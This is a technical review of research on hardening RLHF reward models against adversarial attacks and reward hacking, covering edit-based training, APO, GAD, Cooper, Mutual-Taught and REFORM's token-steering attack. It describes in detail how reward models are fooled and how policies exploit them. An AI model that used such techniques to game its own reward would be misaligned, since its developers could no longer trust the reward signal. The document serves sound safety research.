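Tamber and colleagues, whose attacks on the Skywork-Reward-V2 models often succeeded, also trained reward models to resist such attacks. In their February 2026 study, they treat reward models and search-ranking models as versions of the same thing because both score texts. They used no trained attacker and did not compare their results with Adv-RM.

Most of their training methods make a small change to a response that should not improve it, and penalise the reward model if the score goes up. With $\tilde y$ for the edited copy of a response $y$, the training loss becomes

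$$L(\theta) + w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; r_\theta(x,\tilde y) - r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. If typos raise a response's score from 1 to 3, the penalty is $4w$, and if they lower the score, it is zero. This avoids the need to decide whether the response is bad. The edited copy only has to be no better than the original, which is a fairly safe assumption for a random typo.

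The team tried three kinds of edit:

- random typos, along with deleted, repeated or reordered words;
- word swaps that the model's gradients suggest will raise the score;
- an unrelated sentence inserted into the response.

It also tried two other methods. Projected gradient descent (PGD) slightly changes the numbers that represent each word, in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the model to still rank the pair correctly. Paraphrase training has another language model reword each response and penalises any difference in score between the original and the reworded version. Paraphrasing did little for robustness, so the combined method uses the three edits and PGD.

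The main test used a 3-billion-parameter reward model, prompts from RewardBench 2, and the same 512-step search as the Skywork attacks. An inserted-sentence attack succeeded if adding an unrelated sentence to the chosen response raised its score. The table shows the attack success rates at medium training strength.

| Training method | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent swaps | Inserted sentence | Benchmark accuracy |
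|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Typos and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

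Combined training blocked about a third of the attacks that use typos or gradient-guided swaps. The successful attacks also became harder, and the average number of steps for typo attacks rose from 98 to 276 (counting failed attacks as 512). This is a real improvement, given that training uses only single edits while the attacks can use hundreds.

Training helped much less against fluent swaps, which still succeeded 97% of the time but needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. Stronger training on gradient-guided swaps alone lowered the success rate to 89.7%. The remaining vulnerability to fluent swaps looks like the biggest weakness of training on simple edits, because fluent text is closer to what a policy or Adv-RM's attacker would write.

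However, some of those successes may not be errors. In one of the paper's examples, the rejected response is a set of harmful instructions, and the swaps turn its ending into a muddled warning that such content isn't allowed, so the edited version could partly deserve a higher score.

### The effect of simple edits on RLHF

Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies with ordinary reward models and with combined training at two strengths. They compared the policies on 1,774 prompts from the public benchmarks WildBench and Arena-Hard. Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of answers in both orders on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows the average advantage of the policy named first.

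| Comparison | KL coefficient 0.01 | KL coefficient 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model vs starting policy | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| Combined, medium vs starting policy | +0.34 | +0.32 |
| Combined, high vs starting policy | +0.34 | +0.32 |
| Combined, medium vs ordinary reward model | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Combined, high vs ordinary reward model | +0.07 | +0.10 |

The improvement over the ordinary reward model is statistically significant but small. At the lower KL coefficient, the policy from medium-strength training won 46.3% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 42.6%. The significance test covers variation among prompts, but the paper reports no repeated training runs, so another run could give a somewhat different result. Medium and high strength did not differ significantly.

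Policies trained with the hardened reward models also stayed closer to the starting policy, with lower KL divergence per token than policies trained with the ordinary reward model. The divergence was lowest at high strength. These policies also improved more over the starting policy, so they seem to have gained more per unit of KL divergence. If the hardened reward models had just given the policies less reason to change, one would expect a smaller improvement.

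Hardening the reward model may help even before over-optimisation becomes serious. With the ordinary reward model, the policy did better under the weaker KL penalty (+0.29) than under the stronger one (+0.21). If the policy had already gone well past its peak, it would probably have done better under the stronger penalty. Hardening still improved the result. This study is therefore more encouraging than Adv-RM's synthetic results for a developer who stops training early, though it relies on a single language model judge.

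Higher benchmark accuracy probably doesn't explain the gain. For the 8-billion-parameter reward models, average accuracy was 66.9% with ordinary training, 67.8% at medium strength and 67.1% at high strength. The high-strength model was barely more accurate than the ordinary one and had slightly worse loss on held-out preference data, but the policy trained with it was about as good as the one trained with the medium-strength model.

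### Is a trained attacker necessary?

Developers can evidently get some improvement in RLHF without training an attacker. Training the 3-billion-parameter reward model with the combined method took about 36 hours of H100 time, and the edits rely on a safer assumption than trusting a second reward model's low score. The combined method is the easier place to start for a developer who has done nothing about robustness.

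The study doesn't show that simple edits are as good as a trained attacker. Tamber and colleagues used different preference data, prompts and judges, so their gains aren't comparable with Adv-RM's. They also compared policies after a fixed amount of training, whereas Adv-RM's main benefit is that training can continue longer. The missing experiment is to train an Adv-RM attacker against a reward model hardened with simple edits. If the attacker still succeeded on nearly every prompt, the edits would have missed the faults it exploits.

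Adv-RM showed that particular reward models overrate responses that repeat the prompt, contain gibberish in the middle or lack punctuation. A short program could add these faults to thousands of varied responses using almost no compute, and the labels would be more certain than a second reward model's. The attacker would then be needed mainly to discover new kinds of fault. This might also avoid the overfitting that Bukharin and colleagues saw when they added too many of the attacker's own responses to the training data, but nobody seems to have tried it.

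Other methods that need little extra compute change how the reward model is trained or used, without adding adversarial responses. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a regularisation term, BSR, that discourages extreme scores. In RLHF with RLOO, the resulting reward models cut response length by 40% and raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7%. Liu, Bo and colleagues edit the final layer of an existing reward model. They use a small set of sound and flawed answers to find the directions in the model's internal representation that correspond to particular flaws, and remove those directions from the layer's weights. They report that this improves robustness more than fine-tuning does and requires no further training.

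### Replication and use in practice

No one appears to have independently replicated Adv-RM's RLHF results. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses Adv-RM as a baseline for a rival method, which is a useful outside test but not an attempt to reproduce the original experiments. No developer appears to have reported using Adv-RM to train a released model, although one could have done so without disclosing it.

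NVIDIA, where most of the Adv-RM team worked, used a different defence for a later model. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained a generative reward model for RLHF, a language model that writes out its evaluation of a response. The report cites evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. Policies can still over-optimise against generative reward models, as the one that fell from 803 to 501 Elo did.

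## What happens when the model being aligned is also the attacker?

Adversarial preference optimization (APO) uses the policy itself as the attacker instead of training a separate one. The policy learns to earn reward in the usual way, while the reward model learns to score each of the policy's responses below a "golden" answer to the same prompt. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the scheme in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, 17 months before Adv-RM. It raised the accuracy of a small reward model by about four percentage points, mostly in the first round. Labeling responses this way assumes that the policy never beats the golden answer. That was a fair assumption for policies with 7 billion parameters in 2023, when GPT-4 supplied most of the golden answers, but it becomes less accurate as the policy improves.

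### From a game to a training loss

Cheng and colleagues start with a game over the average scores of the two kinds of answer:

$$\min_{r_\theta}\;\max_{\pi_\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{gold}}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)<\eta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{human}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)<\eta_2$$

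The policy's updates raise the first average, and the reward model's updates lower it relative to the second. The two models take turns, as in a generative adversarial network, and each trains for one epoch per turn.

The first constraint, familiar from RLHF, keeps the policy near the starting policy. The second keeps $p_\theta$ close to $p_{\text{human}}$, where $p_{\text{human}}$ is the probability that a person prefers one response to another, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives from the reward model's scores. This constraint makes the reward model keep predicting human preferences. Without it, the reward model could do well in the game just by learning to recognise who wrote an answer.

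With the policy fixed, the first constraint drops out. The reward model then has to maximise the average gap between a golden answer $y_g$ and a sampled response $y_s$:

$$\max_{r_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y_g) - r_\theta(x,y_s)\big]$$

A reward model trained on the raw gap between scores could keep improving by widening the gap for pairs of responses it already ranks correctly. For stability, Cheng and colleagues replace the raw gap with the Bradley–Terry loss, which hardly changes once that gap is large.

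They turn the second constraint into a penalty with weight $\beta_2$. The divergence splits into two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{human}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\text{human}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the reward model. The second, estimated from human preference pairs, is the Bradley–Terry loss again. The complete loss is therefore

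$$L_{\text{APO}}(\theta) = L(\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{gold}}) + \beta_2\, L(\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{human}})$$

In $\mathcal{D}_{\text{gold}}$, the golden answer is always chosen and the policy's sample rejected. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{human}}$ is the ordinary preference data. Cheng and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted to the golden pairs unless $\beta_2$ was fairly large.

Developers can use their existing code to train the reward model in the game. Training the policy is ordinary RLHF, because the golden answers' average score doesn't depend on the policy.

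### Who writes the golden answers?

The experiments used the Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people chose between two replies to the same dialogue. Cheng and colleagues set aside 20,000 dialogues for training the reward model and 66,000 as prompts for the policy. They asked GPT-4 for a golden answer to each reward-model dialogue.

Many of the results were not gold-standard answers. The dataset contains a lot of harmful requests, and about 5,000 calls to GPT-4 failed because the dialogue broke OpenAI's content rules. For each failed call, the team substituted a refusal chosen at random from a few they had written. When GPT-4 refused in a single line, they asked it "why?" to get a fuller answer. About 1,700 dialogues still had no reply from GPT-4, so the team used the better of the two original responses.

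Up to a quarter of the golden answers could therefore be stock refusals. A policy that explained its refusal in terms of the user's request would still lose to a stock refusal, and the reward model could learn to recognise the stock wording.

Cheng and colleagues claim that the reward model adapts to the policy "without any additional annotation". This is true of the later rounds, which reuse the golden answers and need only new samples from the policy. But the golden answers are also annotation, and they note that these cost far more to collect than comparisons. Here GPT-4 wrote the golden answers instead of people, and the baseline reward model had no access to them. APO used the same human preference data as the baseline, plus thousands of answers from a much stronger model.

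### What the reward model gained

The table shows accuracy on about 4,700 held-out human comparisons. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability the reward model predicts and the share of pairs in which people agree, so 0.03 means a gap of about three percentage points.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| APO, round 1 | 66.73% | 0.033 |
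| APO, round 2 | 67.07% | 0.025 |
| APO, round 3 | 67.56% | 0.031 |
| Extra training on human pairs, no golden answers | 63.53% | 0.041 |
| Raw gap instead of Bradley–Terry loss | 63.94% | 0.067 |
| Golden pairs only, no human pairs | 56.58% | 0.167 |
| Continued from the previous model, round 1 | 64.17% | 0.057 |
| Continued from the previous model, round 2 | 63.61% | 0.087 |
| Continued from the previous model, round 3 | 64.23% | 0.093 |

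The first round added 3.7 percentage points of accuracy, about four fifths of the total gain. With this many pairs, an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the first-round gain is well beyond chance. The 0.8 points from the next two rounds could be noise, but those rounds also added 0.8 points on a separate set of 10,000 pairs, which makes a small real improvement more likely.

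The gain may have little to do with an attack. Extra training on human pairs barely helped, so the golden pairs clearly matter, but Cheng and colleagues didn't separate the effect of GPT-4's answers from that of the policy's samples. First-round samples from a different policy gave almost the same accuracy (67.05%), and replacing old samples with new ones in later rounds added little. A useful control would pair GPT-4's answers with the rejected responses from the human data. If accuracy rose just as much, the policy's role as attacker would be unimportant.

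All the test pairs come from the original dataset, so the test also does not measure whether APO achieves its stated purpose of keeping the reward model accurate on responses from a policy that has moved away from the preference data. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often a policy's sample outscored its golden answer before or after retraining, which would be the most direct measure.

Without the human pairs, the reward model's accuracy fell to 56.58%, not far above guessing. It had learned to tell GPT-4's answers from the policy's, which doesn't help much in choosing between two responses that GPT-4 didn't write. Cheng and colleagues found it too poor to use for aligning a policy.

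The last three rows concern how each round's reward model is initialized. In the main experiments, it starts again from the same pretrained model, LLaMA-7B. Continuing from the previous round's reward model would take less compute. The policy trained this way got the highest average score in the second round, but training failed in the third. The reward model probably became overconfident about the golden answers and human pairs, since these repeat in every round and the calibration error rose.

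### Did the policy improve?

Cheng and colleagues found PPO too slow for their hardware, so they did not test APO with reinforcement learning. They used three simpler methods, which all start by sampling four responses to a prompt and scoring them with the reward model. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the best response. RRHF adds a loss that makes higher-scoring responses more probable than lower-scoring ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses. The table compares one epoch of each method with the starting policy, Alpaca2, which is built on LLaMA-2 7B.

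| Method and reward model | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, ordinary | 35.78% | 20.89% | 43.33% |
| Rejection sampling, APO | 36.43% | 21.40% | 42.17% |
| RRHF, ordinary | 62.77% | 10.22% | 27.01% |
| RRHF, APO | 69.64% | 9.53% | 20.83% |
| DPO, ordinary | 68.86% | 14.90% | 16.24% |
| DPO, APO | 74.22% | 14.87% | 10.91% |

With DPO, APO raised the share of wins by about five points and hardly changed the share of losses, so the gain came from responses that would otherwise have tied. With rejection sampling, wins and losses rose by similar amounts.

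These percentages are too precise to come from the 100 prompts that people judged, so the judge was presumably GPT-4. Since GPT-4 also wrote most of the golden answers, it may favour a policy that has learned its style. Cheng and colleagues report that human annotators also preferred the APO versions, but with 100 prompts a win rate can have a standard error of five percentage points.

They also scored the policies with two reward models trained on the whole Helpful and Harmless training set, one with extra data. These scores are weak evidence because the two models use the same LLaMA-7B base and 20,000 human pairs as the reward models that trained the policies, so they probably share some of their errors. The two models also match human preferences on only 72% to 73% of held-out pairs.

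Subject to that caution, fine-tuning the older Alpaca policy directly on the golden answers raised its score from 0.92 to 1.67, while APO reached 1.25 with rejection sampling, 1.54 with RRHF and 1.92 with DPO. Cheng and colleagues conclude that golden answers help more in APO than in fine-tuning, but only the DPO result supports this for Alpaca, and ordinary DPO already scored 1.84 without golden answers. A fairer test would fine-tune the policy on the golden answers and then run DPO with the ordinary reward model.

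### What happens as the policy catches up?

APO labels responses by their source alone, so a label is wrong whenever the policy's sample is better than the golden answer. Suppose that the quality of golden answers and of the policy's samples varies independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. If golden answers are better by 3 on average, only 1.7% of the labels are wrong. That rises to 24% if the lead shrinks to 1, and to 50% if the two are equally good on average.

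The reward model also stops measuring quality. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best possible score for pairs of this kind is

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\tau$ is the distribution of golden answers and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The score measures how much more often the golden source would write a response than the policy would. When the two distributions match, every response to a prompt gets the same score and the policy has nothing left to learn from.

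The reward model can even score wrong answers above right ones. Suppose that 80% of golden answers to a prompt are right and 20% are wrong. If the policy is right only 20% of the time, right answers score 2.8 points higher than wrong ones. Once the policy is right 90% of the time, wrong answers score 0.8 points higher, and the reward pulls the policy back towards the golden source's error rate. The theorem assumes a reward model that can represent any score function. It also covers only the golden pairs, so the human pairs in APO's loss should weaken this effect.

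*Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which trains a policy on experts' reasoning, reports a version of this problem. As the policy approaches the expert, the critic falls back to random guessing, which destabilises training. The remedy was to show the critic both answers and let it rate them as tied.

Another remedy is to stop labelling text by who wrote it. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a policy's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's answer. Some of the bad examples are expert solutions with deliberate errors added. The good and bad examples then both include text from the expert and the policy, so style is a poor guide to the label.

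### Updating the reward model at every step

Later schemes often update the reward model throughout policy training instead of once per round. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this with generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which uses GPT-5-Chat's responses as the golden answers. GAD trains a reward model to rank these above the policy's answers, with the same Bradley–Terry loss as APO. After one epoch of warm-up, it updates both the policy and the reward model on every batch.

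Their comparison with a frozen reward model is good evidence that continual updates help. When they trained the reward model in advance on a fixed policy's responses and then froze it, the new policy began reward hacking after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With continual updates, training remained stable for thousands of steps. The frozen model was probably easy to exploit, though, because it had been trained only to distinguish GPT-5-Chat's responses from those of one version of the policy, without any human comparisons.

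GAD works without the human pairs that APO needed. This makes sense because GAD aims to imitate GPT-5-Chat, so its reward only has to point from the current policy towards that teacher, not predict human preferences in general.

GAD's gains over plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers were modest. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four prompt sets by about 1.7 points, on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other judges and found gains of 0.1 to 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.1 to 2.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

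In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 52.1 on the main test set, and its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. By that judge's standard, the policy had caught up, and many of the labels that ranked it below the teacher must have been wrong. But a reward model can recognise the teacher's answers even when they are no better than the policy's. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the GAD reward model picked out GPT-5's answer 89% of the time on average.

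A continually updated reward model that learns only from the policy's latest samples can also forget faults that the policy has temporarily stopped exploiting. Ma and colleagues therefore draw half of each training batch from a pool of recent comparisons, which holds 4,096 pairs, or about 16 steps' worth. Using the pool improved average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD with no extra reward model training. In one run of 748 steps, it also reduced from six to one the number of times the reward model ranked the policy's answers above the teacher's in more than half of comparisons.

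The reward model can also learn too fast. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), the reward includes a discriminator's estimate of how realistic the music is. If the discriminator improves much faster than the policy, it scores all of the policy's outputs as equally fake, and the reward becomes uninformative. The training schedule therefore pauses the discriminator until the policy catches up.

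### Cooper and Mutual-Taught

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates both the policy and the reward model in every step but doesn't use the policy's mistakes as negative examples. The task is mathematics, and the reward model is given a reference answer alongside the response. After each policy update, a rule-based checker finds a correct response among the policy's 16 attempts. A second language model rewrites that response to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model is trained to rank the original above the rewrite.

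The checker's errors explain this design. When it marked a response correct, it was right 96% of the time (345 of 360), but it also rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses, which made up 28% of its rejections. Using the policy's rejected attempts as negatives would therefore have added many wrong labels.

With a frozen reward model, the policy based on Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed after about 120 steps. Its training reward rose to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 54.6% before training to 29.7% at the end. Cooper, which updates the reward model during training, reached 58.1% on MATH500. Across five benchmarks, Cooper averaged 58.0% and training on the checker's verdicts alone averaged 57.5%. Updating the reward model prevented the collapse, but a developer with a usable checker could have avoided most of the problem by using the checker as the reward.

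*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite assumption to APO. After each policy update, it marks the new policy's response as chosen and the old policy's as rejected. Both assumptions can hold early in training, when the policy is better than it used to be but still worse than GPT-4.

Mutual-Taught and APO fail in different ways. Once the policy starts reward hacking, Mutual-Taught would label the hacked response as the better one, while APO would correctly rank it below the golden answer. Mutual-Taught filters out pairs in which the old reward model strongly prefers the old response, but a successful hack would pass this filter because that model scores it highly. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited iterations could lead to over-optimisation.

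Mutual-Taught worked well over a short run. The reward model's score on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, mostly because of a gain of more than nine points on reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter policy reached a length-corrected win rate of 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.2% for repeated DPO with a fixed reward model. The updated reward model also helped train a policy from another model family, so the gain wasn't specific to the policy that supplied the data. Like Cheng and colleagues, the team restarted each reward model from the base version to limit overfitting.

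### An accidental attacker or a dedicated one?

A policy in any of these schemes finds errors in the reward model only as a by-product of seeking reward. These errors are relevant by definition, because a policy has exploited them. Adv-RM's dedicated attacker can find errors that ordinary training might never reach, such as a high score for unpunctuated text.

But the policy explores less than a dedicated attacker does. The KL penalty keeps it near the starting policy, and training doesn't push it to find a second way of fooling the reward model while the first still earns high reward. Many of its samples will be ordinary responses that the reward model already scores correctly, and a dedicated attacker learns to avoid producing those. The APO experiments may not have produced much reward hacking, since most of them ran for a single epoch without reinforcement learning.

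An accidental attacker also reveals a fault only after the policy has begun to learn it, when retraining the reward model may come too late or have too little effect. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the policies wrote counselling replies and fiction. Retraining the reward model on the hacking behaviours found during training barely changed its test accuracy (78.48% before and 78.61% after) and did not prevent further hacking. Adding penalties for each new behaviour during training worked better, but this too can act only on hacking that already appears in the policy's responses. A dedicated attacker can search for faults before policy training starts, provided that developers can tell which of its responses are bad. APO's golden answers wouldn't solve that problem for an attacker that sometimes writes good responses, because APO would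 still label responses by who wrote them.

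## Can an attacker be made without reinforcement learning?

Developers can build an attacker without training it on the target reward model's scores. They can prompt a strong language model to rewrite existing responses, or steer a model as it writes by using the target's scores to choose among the likely next words. REFORM, the main steering method, finds faults that a fixed list of edits would miss. Retraining on its output makes a reward model more tolerant of typos and padding in good responses. There is much less evidence that retraining stops the reward model from overrating bad responses, which are the ones a policy exploits.

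### Rewriting responses along named attributes

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4o to rewrite responses one attribute at a time, to explain reward models rather than retrain them. If changing one attribute reverses the reward model's ranking of a pair of responses, that attribute evidently affects the score. For each of 15 attributes chosen in advance, GPT-4o first identifies the words in the response relevant to that attribute, then rewrites the response around those words.

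The method can find a weakness only if someone put the relevant attribute on the list. Some weaknesses, such as a bias towards length or flattery, are easy to guess, but Fein and colleagues also found a bias towards the style of particular language models, which is harder to anticipate.

The rewrites also don't depend on the target's own errors. Jiang and colleagues used the same rewrites for three reward models, which makes the models easy to compare. But GPT-4o gets no feedback from the models' scores, so if a rewrite exposes a fault, GPT-4o can't exploit it further.

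A reversed ranking isn't necessarily an error, either. In a version of the prompt that the REFORM team later used, the language model has to rewrite the better response so that it is worse than the other one. If it succeeds, the reward model should reverse its ranking. Someone still has to label each rewrite before it can be used as training data, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Letting the target choose the next word

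Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, introduced REFORM to search for the target's own errors without a list of attributes. It uses two language models besides the target. One learned from ordinary preference data and tends to write good responses. The other learned from the same data with the labels swapped, so it tends to write bad ones. To produce an overrated bad response, this flipped model writes while the target steers:

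1. The flipped model reads the prompt and the response so far, and lists its five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. The target scores the response so far with each of these tokens added.
3. The program picks the token with the best combination of a high score and a high likelihood, adds it to the response, and repeats the process.

In symbols, the chosen token is

$$\arg\max_{v\in V_k}\Big[r_\theta\big(x,[y_{<i},v]\big) + \alpha\,\log \pi_{\text{flip}}\big(v\mid x,y_{<i}\big)\Big]$$

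where $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $V_k$ the set of $k$ likely tokens, $\pi_{\text{flip}}$ the flipped model and $\alpha$ the weight on likelihood.

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice is safe to eat after a night on the counter, and the flipped model has written "It is". The table shows three invented candidates, with $\alpha = 1$.

| Next word | Probability | Log-likelihood | Target's score | Total |
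|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 60% | −0.51 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| usually | 30% | −1.20 | 2.5 | 1.30 |
| risky | 2% | −3.91 | 4.0 | 0.09 |

The program picks "usually", and the response goes on to give bad advice in a more measured tone that the target overrates. Without the likelihood term, it would pick "risky", and the response would become a correct warning that deserves its high score. Pathmanathan and Huang include the term to keep the text fluent, but it also helps prevent a bad response from turning into a good one. But if the target scored "risky" at 6, the total would be 2.09, the program would pick it, and a correct warning would enter the training data marked as bad.

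The target reward model learned to score complete responses, so its score for a partial response such as "It is usually" is an extrapolation. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that using these scores is theoretically imperfect, but they rely on earlier work that found such scores guide generation well enough in practice.

Steering avoids the need to train an attacker but takes much more computation per response. With five candidates per token and the published code's 512-token limit, one response can require 2,560 evaluations by the target. Adv-RM's attacker needs a long training run, but then generates responses as fast as an ordinary language model.

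### Good responses that the target underrates

REFORM's mirror procedure produces good responses that the target reward model scores too low. The model trained on ordinary preferences proposes tokens, and the program picks one that lowers the target's score.

The formula for this is wrong in the revised version of the paper. It minimises the score plus $\alpha$ times the log-likelihood, which favours unlikely tokens, but the stated purpose is to keep the text coherent. The log-likelihood should be subtracted. The next table uses the same question and opening words, this time with the model that tends to write good responses. The program picks the lowest value.

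| Next word | Probability | Target's score | Score minus log-likelihood | Score plus log-likelihood (as printed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| risky | 60% | 1.0 | 1.51 | 0.49 |
| best | 30% | −0.5 | 0.70 | −1.70 |
| fine | 2% | −2.0 | 1.91 | −5.91 |

With the minus sign, the program picks "best", as in "best thrown away", and the advice stays correct. The printed formula, which lacks the minus sign, picks "fine", the least likely word, and turns a good response into a bad one that deserves its low score. Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, a workshop version, includes the minus sign. The published code also favours likely tokens, so the experiments were probably sound. The code samples from the combined probabilities instead of always taking the most probable token, which may be one reason the steered responses contain so many stray capitals and misspellings.

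Adv-RM doesn't look for underrated responses, but training on them is useful because correcting their scores gives a policy more good options. With Adv-RM's pairs, the reward model could lower its loss just by recognising the attacker's style. Adding underrated responses makes this harder, because steered text is then the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others.

One of the paper's examples shows a clear error of this kind. The prompt asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank. The target gave scores of 3.3 and 2.1 to two replies that helped, and −1.2 to a refusal with odd capitals and spelling. The label "good but underrated" is surely right for that refusal.

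### What if steering changes the quality?

To build the training data, Pathmanathan and Huang start with the 5% of preference pairs that have the lowest Bradley–Terry loss, which are the pairs the target ranks correctly by the widest margins. They cite earlier evidence that such pairs have the most influence on training. For each pair, REFORM generates a steered good response and a steered bad one. The target fails if it scores the bad response above the pair's chosen response or the good response below the rejected one. The new training pairs rank the original chosen response above the steered bad one, and the steered good response above the original rejected one.

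REFORM and APO both label each response solely by which model wrote it. But APO samples responses from the policy without steering them, while REFORM steers the flipped model towards responses that the target scores highly. To the extent that those scores reflect quality, this steers it towards better responses.

The filter can make the labels worse. Suppose 10% of the flipped model's steered responses are good, and the target scores half of the good ones but only a fifth of the bad ones above the chosen response. Then 22% of the responses that pass the filter are good, and these enter the data as rejected responses. A second reward model could catch some of these mistakes, but REFORM doesn't use one.

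The flipped model also learned what "bad" means from the same preference pairs as the target did. If the labellers overrated confident answers, the flipped model would learn to write hesitant ones, and REFORM would rarely produce the confident falsehoods that the target overrates. Pathmanathan and Huang accept a similar limit, since they claim to find only errors that the existing data does not define.

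Even when the flipped model writes a bad response, the label can be of little use, because the original chosen response may be no better. In the paper's example of an overrated bad response, the user asks how to steal personal data, and the dataset's chosen and rejected responses and the steered response all help the user do it. The steered response is full of misspellings but scored 6.0, while the chosen one scored 3.4. Training on this pair teaches the reward model to prefer a better-spelled harmful answer, which does little for safety.

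Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that developers could have people label the steered responses, but they used the automatic labels because of the cost.

### Does steering find more faults than prompting?

The main experiments built both the reward models and the policies on Mistral 7B, an open language model. The preference data came from the Helpful and Harmless dataset and from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with 512 test examples from each. The experiments compared REFORM with attribute-based prompting and with a simple prompt for a random change to the text. Each method had one attempt per example.

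REFORM found underrated versions of good responses where the two prompting methods mostly failed. It had no such advantage with bad responses, because both prompting methods found overrated versions and REFORM's coverage was lower than for good responses. Using ten or more candidate tokens instead of five helped but made the text less readable, so the team kept five to avoid training on meaningless responses. On this evidence, a developer who mainly wants overrated bad responses has little reason to prefer steering to a one-line prompt.

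The measure of whether a response kept its class also covers only harmfulness. Gemini 2.5, a Google language model, rated each response's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a steered response did well if its rating stayed close to the original's. A good response could therefore become much less accurate or helpful and still count as good.

The team also computed separate averages for how often responses kept their class, how readable they were and how often they fooled the target. If 80% of responses kept their class and 80% fooled the target, the share that did both could be from 60% to 80%. It would probably be near the lower end, because a bad response that steering has made good is especially likely to score well and so count as fooling the target.

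REFORM adapts to the reward model it attacks. When Pathmanathan and Huang attacked a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 14B, the steered responses exploited a weakness with multilingual text that the Mistral model didn't have. A fixed list of attributes would cover this weakness only if someone had already suspected it.

### The robustness test covers only good responses

To test the hardened reward models, Pathmanathan and Huang had Llama-3 70B pad out the chosen response in each test pair, or capitalise, repeat or misspell its harmful words. They then measured how much less often the reward model ranked the edited response above the unedited rejected one. The conference version of *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) reports an average improvement of 35% to 45% across the Mistral and Qwen models, but a slight drop for capitalised words. If the improvement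 is relative, a 50% loss would shrink to about 30%. The hardened Mistral models were more robust than those trained with RRM, the method that adds off-topic responses.

These edits resemble the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang describe their examples of steered responses as verbose, misspelled or oddly capitalised, so the reward model had already seen chosen responses with three of the four faults. The test is still useful because a language model made the edits without steering.

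A more serious problem is that the test never edits a bad response. A reward model could do well by giving all messy text higher scores, and two of the paper's examples suggest that this happened to some extent. (The second column of scores in these examples is mislabeled but appears to belong to the hardened model.) In one, padding ran a question and its answer together into a single unfinished sentence. The ordinary model's score fell from 4.6 to −15.4, while the hardened model's rose from 3.8 to 4.5. The fall was clearly too large, but most readers would also prefer the original.

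The other example starts from one of the replies that help with the cyberattack. The dataset marks this reply as the better of two harmful answers. After an edit repeated the reply's harmful words, its score fell from 3.3 to −8.4 under the ordinary model but rose from 3.4 to 8.8 under the hardened one. The robustness test counts the hardened model's result as a success because the edited reply still outscores the rejected one, even though the higher score went to a harmful reply.

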